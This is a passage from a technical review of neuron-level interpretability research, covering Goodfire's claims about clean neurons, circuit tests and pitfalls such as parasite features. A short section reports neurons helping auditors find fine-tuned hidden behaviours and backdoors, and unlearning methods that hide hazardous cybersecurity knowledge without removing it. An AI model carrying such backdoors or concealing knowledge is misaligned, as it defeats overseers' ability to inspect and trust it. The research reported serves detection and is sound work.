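About 200 neurons were nearly perfect on both measures, and Arora and colleagues report that about 100 are enough to control the form of the verb. These counts treat one neuron at two token positions as two nodes. They also leave out attention, which kept working normally, so the circuit doesn't explain how the subject's number reaches the position where the model chooses the verb.

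A variation on this experiment may be more useful than the main result for finding gates. Arora and colleagues repeated the search without pairs, measuring each neuron's contribution relative to an activation of zero, and their main findings held. A neuron that marks the end of a clause such as "that the managers like" can score well in this version. Such a neuron could be one input to a gate, but it would score close to zero on the original pairs, which differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Testing whether it gates the effect of the subject would still take the usual four runs.

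In Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, they also reproduced the Dallas–Texas–Austin circuit that Lindsey and colleagues had traced in Haiku with a transcoder. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering them changed the model's answer, so the model uses those steps. One could test whether the last step is an AND of "Texas" and "capital" by steering the Texas neurons in a question about a state's governor. If it is an AND, the model shouldn't name Austin.

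### Are neurons "already clean"?

A circuit of 100 neurons only helps explain a decision if people can tell what the neurons do. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, Nick Cammarata argued that they mostly can. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models are easy to understand, though not specifically in reaching it through neurons. Goodfire has since deprecated an earlier interface based on learned features, which it introduced in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

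From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. These are percentages of poles, and each neuron has two, one for each sign. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in about 81% of neurons, and even those neurons could have two jobs, one per pole.

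Cammarata warns that the figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". One neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic, but weakly on text about other topics, including other voyages and steam engines. A tool that examined only the preceding text also found functions for this neuron that seemed unrelated, until Cammarata noticed that it was often active when the next word was "boat".

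He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect additional patterns during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The final list looks arbitrary to someone who doesn't know the steps. Such a neuron computes something like an OR over related patterns, so a rule that uses it needs a label covering the later additions as well as the original.

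The essay also withdraws an earlier example of a combination. In the image model InceptionV1, a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and in 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to be a way of storing the car for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. Whether or not he is right about this circuit, this is the correct thing to check, because a pattern across several neurons is a combining unit only if a later part of the model uses it.

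Many readers compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI had been able to interpret in 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. The earlier one was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. Since the model is the same, most of the increase seems to come from better tools and a different standard of judgement.

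Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He objects to the loose definition of a single-meaning neuron and worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. His example, reported by Hindustan Times, is a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world when it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks.

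The example is deliberately absurd, but this objection is the more important of the two for anyone interested in gates. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a list of those meanings would not include the rules that combine them. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, and a later unit could depend on any of those pairs. Cammarata replies to the complaint about definitions that little depends on a single score, and that the important question is why things share a neuron. This reply doesn't address the objection about combinations. Answering that objection requires tracing what other neurons do with a neuron's output.

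### From the texts that activate a neuron to its role

Tigges and colleagues trace this in the technical companion to the essay. They study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They set out three results that would have counted against using neurons as the units of analysis. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, in which case the meaningful units would be directions or groups of neurons. A neuron's extreme activations might occur on inputs too varied to describe briefly. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron is active and how strongly.

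To find a neuron's role, they trace which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output. This small graph is the neuron's subcircuit. It need not be a gating sub-circuit, because the earlier neurons' effects may simply add up. The same neuron can have different subcircuits in different texts, so they group similar subcircuits into clusters called "modes". Whether the texts in a mode have similar subjects is a secondary question.

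Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that shows why this order makes sense. It is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by subject, the neuron has two unrelated meanings, but in both cases it makes the same contribution by promoting the word "John".

Most neurons in the Goodfire study have one mode that accounts for all or nearly all of their causal importance. The others have only a few important modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as one that is mainly for Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

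Later layers need a way to tell Colorado from tornadoes. Two simple gates could do this, as in the following example with invented neurons and numbers. Let $c$ be the activation of the ambiguous neuron and $w$ the activation of a neuron for severe weather. One later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-w)$ and promotes "Denver". Another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(c+w-1)$ and promotes "shelter".

| Text | $c$ | $w$ | "Denver" neuron | "Shelter" neuron |
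|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holiday in Colorado | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A tornado in Kansas | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A hurricane in Florida | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A blizzard in Colorado | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ambiguous neuron feeds both a veto and an AND, so its effect depends on the weather neuron. In the last row, the sketch mistakes a blizzard in Colorado for a tornado. A model would need another input, such as a neuron for place names, to avoid this mistake. If a real model used gates like these, switching the weather neuron on in the holiday text should reduce "Denver" and raise "shelter", and switching it off in the Kansas text should do the reverse.

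A neuron with two meanings can be harmless if later neurons receive enough context to tell the meanings apart. A researcher who studies the neuron alone sees a confusing list of texts, but the sub-circuits show its two distinct uses.

If one traces a neuron's subcircuits only on texts where it is active, the graph can't contain the units that would have turned it off, for the same reason that attribution graphs miss vetoes. A neuron with the rule "A unless B" would then appear to have only one mode, A. The number of modes also depends on how finely one clusters, so it is most informative when compared with a baseline, such as the random directions that the paper includes. A random direction also has texts that activate it strongly, and one could cluster those in the same way.

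### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues had research agents (language models that run experiments) write a description of each neuron, then tested whether the descriptions were good enough to predict the neurons' behaviour. They have several kinds of evidence, and only part of it comes from changing something inside the model.

| Question | What they did | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
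| Do weak activations matter? | Ablated the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations | Intervention in the model | Loss rose by 2.9% |
| How many roles does a neuron have? | Traced and clustered its subcircuits | Attribution | Usually one, or one dominant role |
| Is the neuron active in this passage? | Gave a judge model the description | Prediction | 95% accuracy against random text |
| How active is it at each token? | Had a model simulate the activations from the description | Prediction, scored by its effect on the model | Recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablation |
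| What would activate it most? | Wrote new texts from the description | Intervention on the text | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens |

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not a passage activates the neuron. In 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also wrongly pick out 4,995 others. Fewer than 2% of the passages it picked out would be correct.

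Tests on random text can hardly distinguish one rule from another, because random text seldom mentions bleach or ammonia. The description "bleach" would score very well on such a test even for a neuron that needs both.

The simulation test is more demanding, because the predicted activations have to be good enough to replace the neuron's real ones. The 73% is a share only of the damage that could be restored. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be restored, the simulation would restore about 0.0058, or 58% of the total. The figure also applies only where the neuron is highly active. An AND neuron is highly active in only one of its four cases, so a description could score well there and be wrong about the other three.

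Writing new texts comes closest to showing what drives a neuron, because the researchers choose the input. With a wrong description, it is hard to write texts that activate the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. But a text that mentions bleach and ammonia in every sentence would strongly activate an additive neuron as well as an AND neuron. Removing one of the two chemicals from the successful texts would test which rule the neuron follows, and would take very little work.

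The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that an explanation is most valuable in situations nobody has seen before, and asks what the texts in the study contained. The post suggests testing patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Nanda's pointed objects and socks belong on the same list. If two concepts almost never occur together in the texts, every description can be accurate on those texts and still leave out what happens when they do.

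### Fewer neurons in proportion, more in number

The ablation result is evidence about how many neurons a combination might involve. In Newgas's toy networks, hundreds of weak activations together computed each AND. If Qwen worked mainly that way, removing its weakest activations should have ruined its performance.

The rise in loss was small but not negligible. If the loss was originally 2, a 2.9% rise takes it to 2.058, and the model then gives the correct next token about 6% less probability on average (a geometric average). The damage could be much larger on a few rare tokens that depend on an unusual combination. The model also still used many neurons, keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 in the chosen experts of each layer (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*).

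Those 4,096 neurons exclude the "shared expert", which processes every token and which Goodfire left untouched. inneratom-ai finds that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

The main contribution of inneratom-ai is to repeat the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, in which every token uses the whole MLP layer, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, the study found how many neurons must be kept on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

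| Dense family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with model size in all four families. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. The data therefore support both the view that larger models are proportionally sparser and the view that they contain more to explain at each token.

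Part of the increase may come from how the study sets its limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms. The limit allows a rise of 0.087 when the loss is 3, but only 0.058 when the loss is 2. Repeating the study with a fixed absolute limit would show how much this matters.

A higher total also does not mean that each decision takes more neurons, because a large model may make many more decisions at each token, each with a small circuit. The subject-verb circuit in Llama 3.1 8B had about 100 to 200 neurons because Arora and colleagues measured only the choice between two verb forms, whereas the loss covers everything that helps predict the next token.

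In mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when measured on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

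A neuron in an expert can affect the output only if the router chooses that expert and the neuron's own inputs activate it. If the router's choice reflects a concept, that concept is an additional input to the neuron's gate, even though it doesn't appear in the neuron's weights. A description of the gate based only on tokens that reach the expert would omit that concept.

### A steering vector with a condition

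Shone and Dunlap study what a neuron's output vector contributes to the model's output, as well as what activates the neuron. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This is compatible with the older finding that neurons are active on unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron shows. That neuron's sign would also mislead many searches. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. An existing automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

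Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. This makes connections between neurons several layers apart easier to interpret. To make a model get a fact wrong, however, they usually had to change many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A search for a single combining unit may therefore fail on facts, and ablating neurons one at a time would make most of them look unimportant, as happens with the inputs to an OR gate.

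Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". Kalajdzievski built the same arrangement by hand, with a detector that controls whether a fixed vector is added to the stream. In a neuron, training sets both the condition and the vector. Steering with the output vector alone therefore tests what happens once the condition holds, but not which concepts satisfy it.

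Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons in open models, based on which texts activate each neuron and what the neuron contributes. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had fine-tuned into models.

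One of those behaviours is a backdoor, which a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. A backdoor is a gate by design, and the researchers know its condition in advance, so it is a good test for methods of finding gates. The post also reports that most of the methods tested for making models "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resemble backdoors. In this report's terms, that suggests a veto, in which the model recalls the fact unless the text looks hazardous.

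### Reading a condition from the weights

All of these methods run the model on many texts. For neurons in the first layer, we can also learn a lot from the weights, because the inputs are still close to the original token encodings. Attention makes this harder, because the denominator of each attention weight depends on every other token in the text.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) gets round this in GPT-2 small. Some heads spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on what the tokens are, so their denominators stay close to an average value. The study measures typical denominators on one "calibration text" and then treats them as constants. If $D$ is the constant, and $s_j$ and $v_j$ are the match score and the value vector at position $j$, the head's output becomes

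$$\sum_j \frac{e^{s_j}}{D}\,v_j$$

Each token's contribution now doesn't depend on the other tokens. Adding the outputs of several such heads gives a linear summary of the surrounding text, and multiplying this summary by a neuron's input weights shows which words raise or lower its activation.

One of the neurons found this way distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. With invented numbers, "colour" might add 0.3 to the neuron's input and "color" subtract 0.3, so a text with three British spellings and one American one would give a total of 0.6. Before the activation function, the neuron applies the additive rule to many weak inputs, so no single word decides the result. This differs from a gate with two or three strong inputs, although the neuron's label, "Commonwealth English", sounds just as simple.

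## Why a causal effect may not settle what a sub-circuit does

Suppose a researcher has tested a circuit for bleach and ammonia, and every intervention had the predicted effect. The case for a gating sub-circuit then consists of two premises and a conclusion:

1. Intervening on these units changes whether the model warns the user.
2. The changes match those that the rule "bleach and ammonia" predicts.
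3. Therefore, the model normally decides whether to warn by that rule.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because the premises describe what happens when someone alters the model's activations, while the conclusion is about how the model works when its activations are left alone. The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as strong as the case against other explanations of the same results.

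### More than one rule can fit the same network

Suppose a unit's activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two cleaners the text mentions. A later neuron subtracts 1, applies a ReLU, and promotes a warning. One researcher concludes that the unit counts cleaners and the later neuron computes the AND. Another takes 0 and 1 to mean "no" and 2 to mean "yes", and concludes that the unit already represents the AND and the later neuron passes it on. Both correctly predict what happens every time they copy the unit's activation from one prompt to another.

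Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity in trained networks. They trained very small networks on Boolean functions, including exclusive-or in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. At that size they could check every candidate explanation, and they did so in two ways:

- **Starting from the circuit.** They listed the sub-networks that compute exclusive-or without the rest of the network. For each one, they looked for logic gates that the neurons' activations could stand for. A set of gates was valid if running a step of the network and then translating the result into gates gave the same answer as translating first and then running the step in the gates.
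- **Starting from the rule.** They wrote down two algorithms for exclusive-or and searched all sets of neurons for places where swapping activations had the effect that the algorithm predicts.

Neither search gave a unique answer. Many sub-networks computed exclusive-or perfectly, and a single sub-network could have several valid sets of gates. Both algorithms matched the network on every swap, and each did so in more than one place. These networks acquired their multiple circuits in ordinary training, unlike the exclusive-or network that Hadad and colleagues designed by hand to contain several faithful circuits.

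One reply is that the tests were too easy. Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, which give 16 pairs of base and source for a swap, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model allows far more tests, but it also has far more sets of neurons in which a wrong explanation could fit by chance.

Other interventions can distinguish explanations that swaps cannot. In the counting example, the researchers could add 1 to the unit's activation. With neither cleaner in the prompt, the activation rises from 0 to 1 and the model still gives no warning. With one cleaner, the activation rises from 1 to 2 and the model warns. If 0 and 1 both simply meant "no", adding 1 should have had the same effect in both cases, so the counting explanation is better.

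Méloux and colleagues also discuss a more pragmatic reply, that we may not need a unique explanation if several predict and control the behaviour equally well. This is fairly persuasive for gating sub-circuits. Under both explanations of the counting unit, the model warns only when both cleaners are present. That is enough to predict warnings, but editing or monitoring the gate requires knowing which unit combines the concepts. The tests can therefore support the rule without showing where the model computes it or whether a second circuit computes it too.

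### A flexible enough translation fits any rule

When a concept is spread over many neurons, there may be no single neuron whose activation can be swapped to change it. Researchers then train an alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. One coordinate is supposed to represent the concept, such as whether the text mentions ammonia. To intervene, they apply $\phi$ to the activations, replace that coordinate with its value from another prompt, convert back with $\phi^{-1}$, and run the rest of the model.

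Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then any network can match any algorithm. The proof needs fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, some activations at the layer lead to it. $\phi$ can then work like a lookup table, matching each prompt's activations to whatever the algorithm would have computed for that prompt. Its inverse can pick activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. $\phi$ then contains the whole algorithm, and the network contributes only its ability to produce each answer.

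Their experiments show this in practice. On the task of filling in the missing name, their maps reached 100% agreement with the proposed algorithm in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The maps could also match the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. In an older experiment on judging which items are equal, the first layer had seemed the easiest to match to the algorithms. This pattern disappeared with more powerful maps, so even a conclusion about where a model computes something can depend on the choice of map.

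The proof no longer applies if researchers restrict $\phi$, usually to linear functions, but they may then miss concepts that the model stores non-linearly, such as numbers arranged on a helix. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match. The complexity of $\phi$ is still somewhat informative, since the $\phi$ needed for a perfect match became simpler as the Pythia models trained. Repeating the search on a copy of the model with random weights also helps. If the copy scores as well as the trained model, the score is not evidence about what the trained model learned.

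This objection defeats the inference when the map $\phi$ is unrestricted. It is weak against a test on one neuron, or on a sparse autoencoder feature chosen beforehand, because the researcher cannot keep adjusting a map until the intervention succeeds.

### The intervention can supply a missing connection

Even a linear map can be misleading, because changing activations along one direction can make a model behave as if a concept had changed even though the effect runs through a "dormant parallel pathway" (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*).

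In an invented example, a layer has two coordinates, $r$ and $w$. $r$ records whether the text mentions ammonia, but no later layer uses it. A positive $w$ makes the model warn, but $w$ is 0 on every prompt in the test. The researcher copies activations from a prompt that mentions ammonia into one that doesn't.

| Activations | $r$ | $w$ | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without ammonia | −1 | 0 | no |
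| Prompt with ammonia | 1 | 0 | no |
| First prompt, after swapping only $r$ | 1 | 0 | no |
| First prompt, after swapping only $w$ | −1 | 0 | no |
| First prompt, after swapping the component along the diagonal | 0 | 1 | yes |

The two prompts differ in $r$, so they differ along the diagonal. Correcting that difference adds 1 to both coordinates, and the increase in $w$ causes the warning. The swap thus turns "ammonia" into a warning, which the model never does here, as the second row shows.

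Makelov and colleagues conclude only that this kind of patching needs more evidence behind it. Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. In the example, if the model itself changed both $r$ and $w$ whenever a text mentioned ammonia, the diagonal would be the right direction to swap. Swapping $w$ alone distinguishes the two cases, because it has no effect in the table but would cause a warning if the model itself changed $w$.

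Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, a later paper by some of the same researchers who proved the result about unrestricted maps, describe a more general version of the problem. In a parasite feature, the intervention joins a direction that separates two kinds of input to an unrelated direction that changes the output. The model may use both directions, but not together. If $d$ is the direction that separates the inputs, $s$ is the one that changes the output, and the two are at right angles, the swap becomes

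$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big[d\cdot(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})\big]\,(d+\lambda s)$$

The swap measures the difference between the prompts along $d$ and adds $\lambda$ times that difference along $s$. Suppose sentences about men lie between −1.1 and −0.9 along $d$, and sentences about women between 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose also that the model predicts a plural verb when the activations are above 1 along $s$, and that all these sentences lie between −3 and −2, where it predicts a singular verb. With $\lambda = 3$, swapping from a sentence about a woman into one about a man moves the activations at least 5.4 along $s$, past 1, so the verb becomes plural. Swapping between two sentences about men moves them at most 0.6, so the verb stays singular. These results make it look as if the model makes verbs plural for women, even though it predicts a singular verb for every original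 sentence.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always do this if both directions exist and the groups are compact enough along $d$. They prove a similar result for rotations, the most restricted maps in common use, under stricter conditions. They also trained maps to find the rule "feminine subject, plural verb" in Pythia-1B. The model handles English agreement well, and such a rule would not help it. Rotations had some effect but did not work consistently. Adding an unrestricted linear map on only two coordinates produced strong effects on sentences not used to train the maps.

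Nobody would believe that rule, so finding it does no harm. Their other main example is more worrying, because a published benchmark for interpretability methods proposes it as a plausible account of how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. On this account, the model has a variable for whether the last digits add up to more than 9, in which case it carries a 1. Using the same kind of map, the researchers could swap this variable's value between sums with the predicted effect. For example, 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so a successful swap from the second sum into the first changes the answer from 91 to 81.

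By the usual standard, this would count as finding the carry variable. Further checks suggest otherwise:

- Ablating the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Ablating random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. If the model had lost its only record of carrying, it should have got roughly half of all sums wrong.
- The same method could use the carry to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No method of addition has such a rule.
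- The team moved activations to points all over the two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For a real feature, the number of the subject in a sentence, the two directions coincided.

The ablation result is not conclusive, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the ablation. The model may also have a carry variable that it stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues show only that the swaps were not evidence for such a variable.

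A parasite feature works like one of Kalajdzievski's hand-built conditional circuits, except that researchers build it by accident and it exists only during the intervention. So when researchers choose a direction because swaps along it succeed, and have no other evidence for it, they can't infer from that success what the sub-circuit does.

Neurons are less prone to this problem. The model's own weights connect the direction that activates a neuron to the direction the neuron adds to the residual stream, so raising its activation uses a connection the model already has, though it may do so at a strength that never occurs in real text. Sparse autoencoder features are harder to judge. Sutter and colleagues speculate that an autoencoder could also merge two unrelated directions into one feature, but they did not test this.

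### Circuits that vary between prompts or serve every task

The premises may rest on a few dozen prompts, while the conclusion is about what the model normally does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how far circuits carry over between prompts and whether they are specific to one task. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean expressions, filling in the missing name, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions.

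For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit using integrated gradients and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of units in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. A circuit is consistent if it contains most of each prompt's top 10%. It is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. They repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoder features as the units.

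| Units | Models | Share of a prompt's list in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | all five | 88.6% (median) | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | all five | 3.9% (median) | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Gemma-2-2B | 9.4% (mean) | 29.7% of original accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Gemma-2-2B | 17.3% (mean) | 28.3% of original accuracy |

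Circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent but hardly task-specific. Ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the right one. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLP layers. Removing a whole layer is likely to damage many abilities, so a fall in accuracy is weak evidence of how the model does any one task.

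Gating sub-circuits are made of much smaller units, so the rows for neurons and features matter more here. Their specificity is encouraging, and their low consistency is less of a problem than it looks. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 10% is about 24,000 neurons for each prompt, many of them presumably unimportant. The average task circuit still had 2,242 neurons, each of which was on the list for at least half of the prompts. The circuit that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement had only 100 to 200 neurons. A small, stable gate could easily be part of the shared 2,242 while the rest of the list changes from prompt to prompt.

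The names task shows a more serious problem. The prompts shared 256 autoencoder features, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features instead cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The model may therefore follow the same rule on every prompt but use different units each time, so a researcher who traces one prompt could describe the rule correctly and still ablate the wrong units on the next.

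The choice of method can affect which components a circuit includes more than the choice of task does. For heads and MLP layers, integrated gradients and relevance patching produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Integrated gradients alone produced circuits for two different tasks with an average overlap of 0.56.

Li and Subramani also consider that shared parts may be a sign of good design, because a model that reuses its components may generalise better. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 helps with sums and with the years in citations. Ablating this feature should harm both tasks, even though the feature seems to do the same job in each. An account of what a unit does can therefore be correct even when specificity is low, as long as the account also covers the unit's other uses.

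This objection limits conclusions about neurons and features to the prompts that researchers tested. It is stronger for heads and MLP layers, because damage from ablating them is evidence of a task-specific role only if ablating another task's circuit does less damage. We don't yet know whether larger models or tasks with several steps show the same pattern.

### The right unit with the wrong name

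A researcher can also find a real gate and describe it wrongly. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that this method ignores what the feature does to the model's output.

One study tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results on sparse autoencoders using public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded in extracting features and steering the model with them, but the results of steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. The study's title mentions "coffee" and "coffins", which share their first four letters but have no obvious connection in meaning.

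The same kind of mistake could affect a gate. Suppose the feature that researchers call "ammonia" is also active on "ammunition". Every test on prompts about bleach and ammonia would succeed, because the feature is active on those prompts and affects the combining unit. But the model's actual rule would be "bleach and either ammonia or ammunition", so it might also warn about toxic gas when someone asks how to clean an ammunition box with bleach.

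Researchers often use steering to check such labels, but it can be a weak test. Ronge and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers raised a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum, the model's advice for getting to a nearby grocery store changed from walking to walking across the bridge. This fits the label, but "bridges" would fit at least as well.

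If a feature is mislabeled, the measured causal effect and interaction still hold, but conclusions about the named concept apply only to texts where the label is accurate. This is also the easiest problem to fix, because researchers can write texts before intervening that distinguish the proposed label from the most similar alternatives. A feature for ammonia should be active on "NH₃" and preferably on the German "Ammoniak", but not on "ammunition" or on household chemicals in general.

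### Which further tests would help

Testing a circuit on new prompts is a good way to catch wrong labels and circuits that work on only a few sentences, but it does not reliably catch parasite features. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, a map connected the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, to whether Llama 3.1 8B described the sentiment as positive or negative. The test used nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, such as "breakfast" and "concert". Swaps between topics still raised the probability of the intended answer relative to the other by a factor of 37 on average. The new words had much the same geometry as the old ones, so the false connection worked on them too.

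A stronger safeguard is to use the same method to search the model for rules known to be false. Suppose a researcher thinks a rule is as likely to be true as false, and true rules always pass the test. If 95% of false rules also pass, a pass raises the probability that the rule is true only from 50% to 51%. If 5% of false rules pass, it raises the probability to 95%. For the carry variable, the method succeeded with all nine of the false amounts, so its success with 10 is very little evidence that the rule with 10 is true. Few studies of circuits report this comparison, although it requires no new tools.

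Another weakness is that a circuit may be unstable. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) presents a method for finding provably stable circuits, which leaves out components whose place in the circuit can't be shown to be stable. In a circuit for recognising African crocodiles, the method kept neurons for features such as teeth and left out one for birds, a misleading cue. The resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate than those from existing methods, had up to 80% fewer components, and remained reliable on images unlike the original ones.

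These are best-case figures, and the crocodile circuit comes from image recognition. If the method works as well for language models, it could help with circuits that change from prompt to prompt. It would not help to choose between several stable circuits that all fit, or rule out a parasite feature, which can be just as stable as the two directions it joins.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out which conclusions each kind of result can support. The table applies its principles to the bleach and ammonia circuit.

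| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe finds "ammonia" in the activations | The information is there | Whether the model uses it |
| Ablating or steering a unit changes the warning | The unit affects the warning | What the unit does |
| The effects appear where and when an AND rule predicts, and unrelated quantities stay the same | The unit combines the two concepts | How it works with other units |
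| Interventions on several units separate the possible arrangements | How the units depend on one another | Whether the same holds elsewhere |
| The arrangement recurs across prompts, training runs or models | A more general mechanism | Which differences between the cases matter |

Every row also depends on how the researcher measured the result, including which ablation and output measure they used. Hu and colleagues add that the choice of what unit to study is itself a hypothesis, so a researcher who finds a neuron for ammonia should also check whether the information remains elsewhere in the model without that neuron.

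The main examples of this problem come from neuroscience, where researchers have faced it for decades. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song immediately, but the birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect comes partly from the disturbance to downstream regions, so it doesn't show that the silenced region produces the song. Ablating a unit in a language model can mislead in a similar way, because later layers also respond to the disturbance.

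An experiment on mice shows the value of disabling parts of a system together as well as separately. While a mouse waits to make a movement, an area in each half of its brain maintains activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. These results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and help restore the other. Silencing only one side could not have revealed this, just as removing only one input cannot reveal an OR rule.

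The proposal reports no new experiments and doesn't set a standard for how much evidence each step requires, so two researchers could accept all of its principles and still disagree about whether a particular gate is real. The proposal does make it easier to see when a claim goes beyond its evidence. For example, the experiment on Haiku's pre-eclampsia features shows that they affect the model's question, but it doesn't show that they combine pregnancy with high blood pressure.
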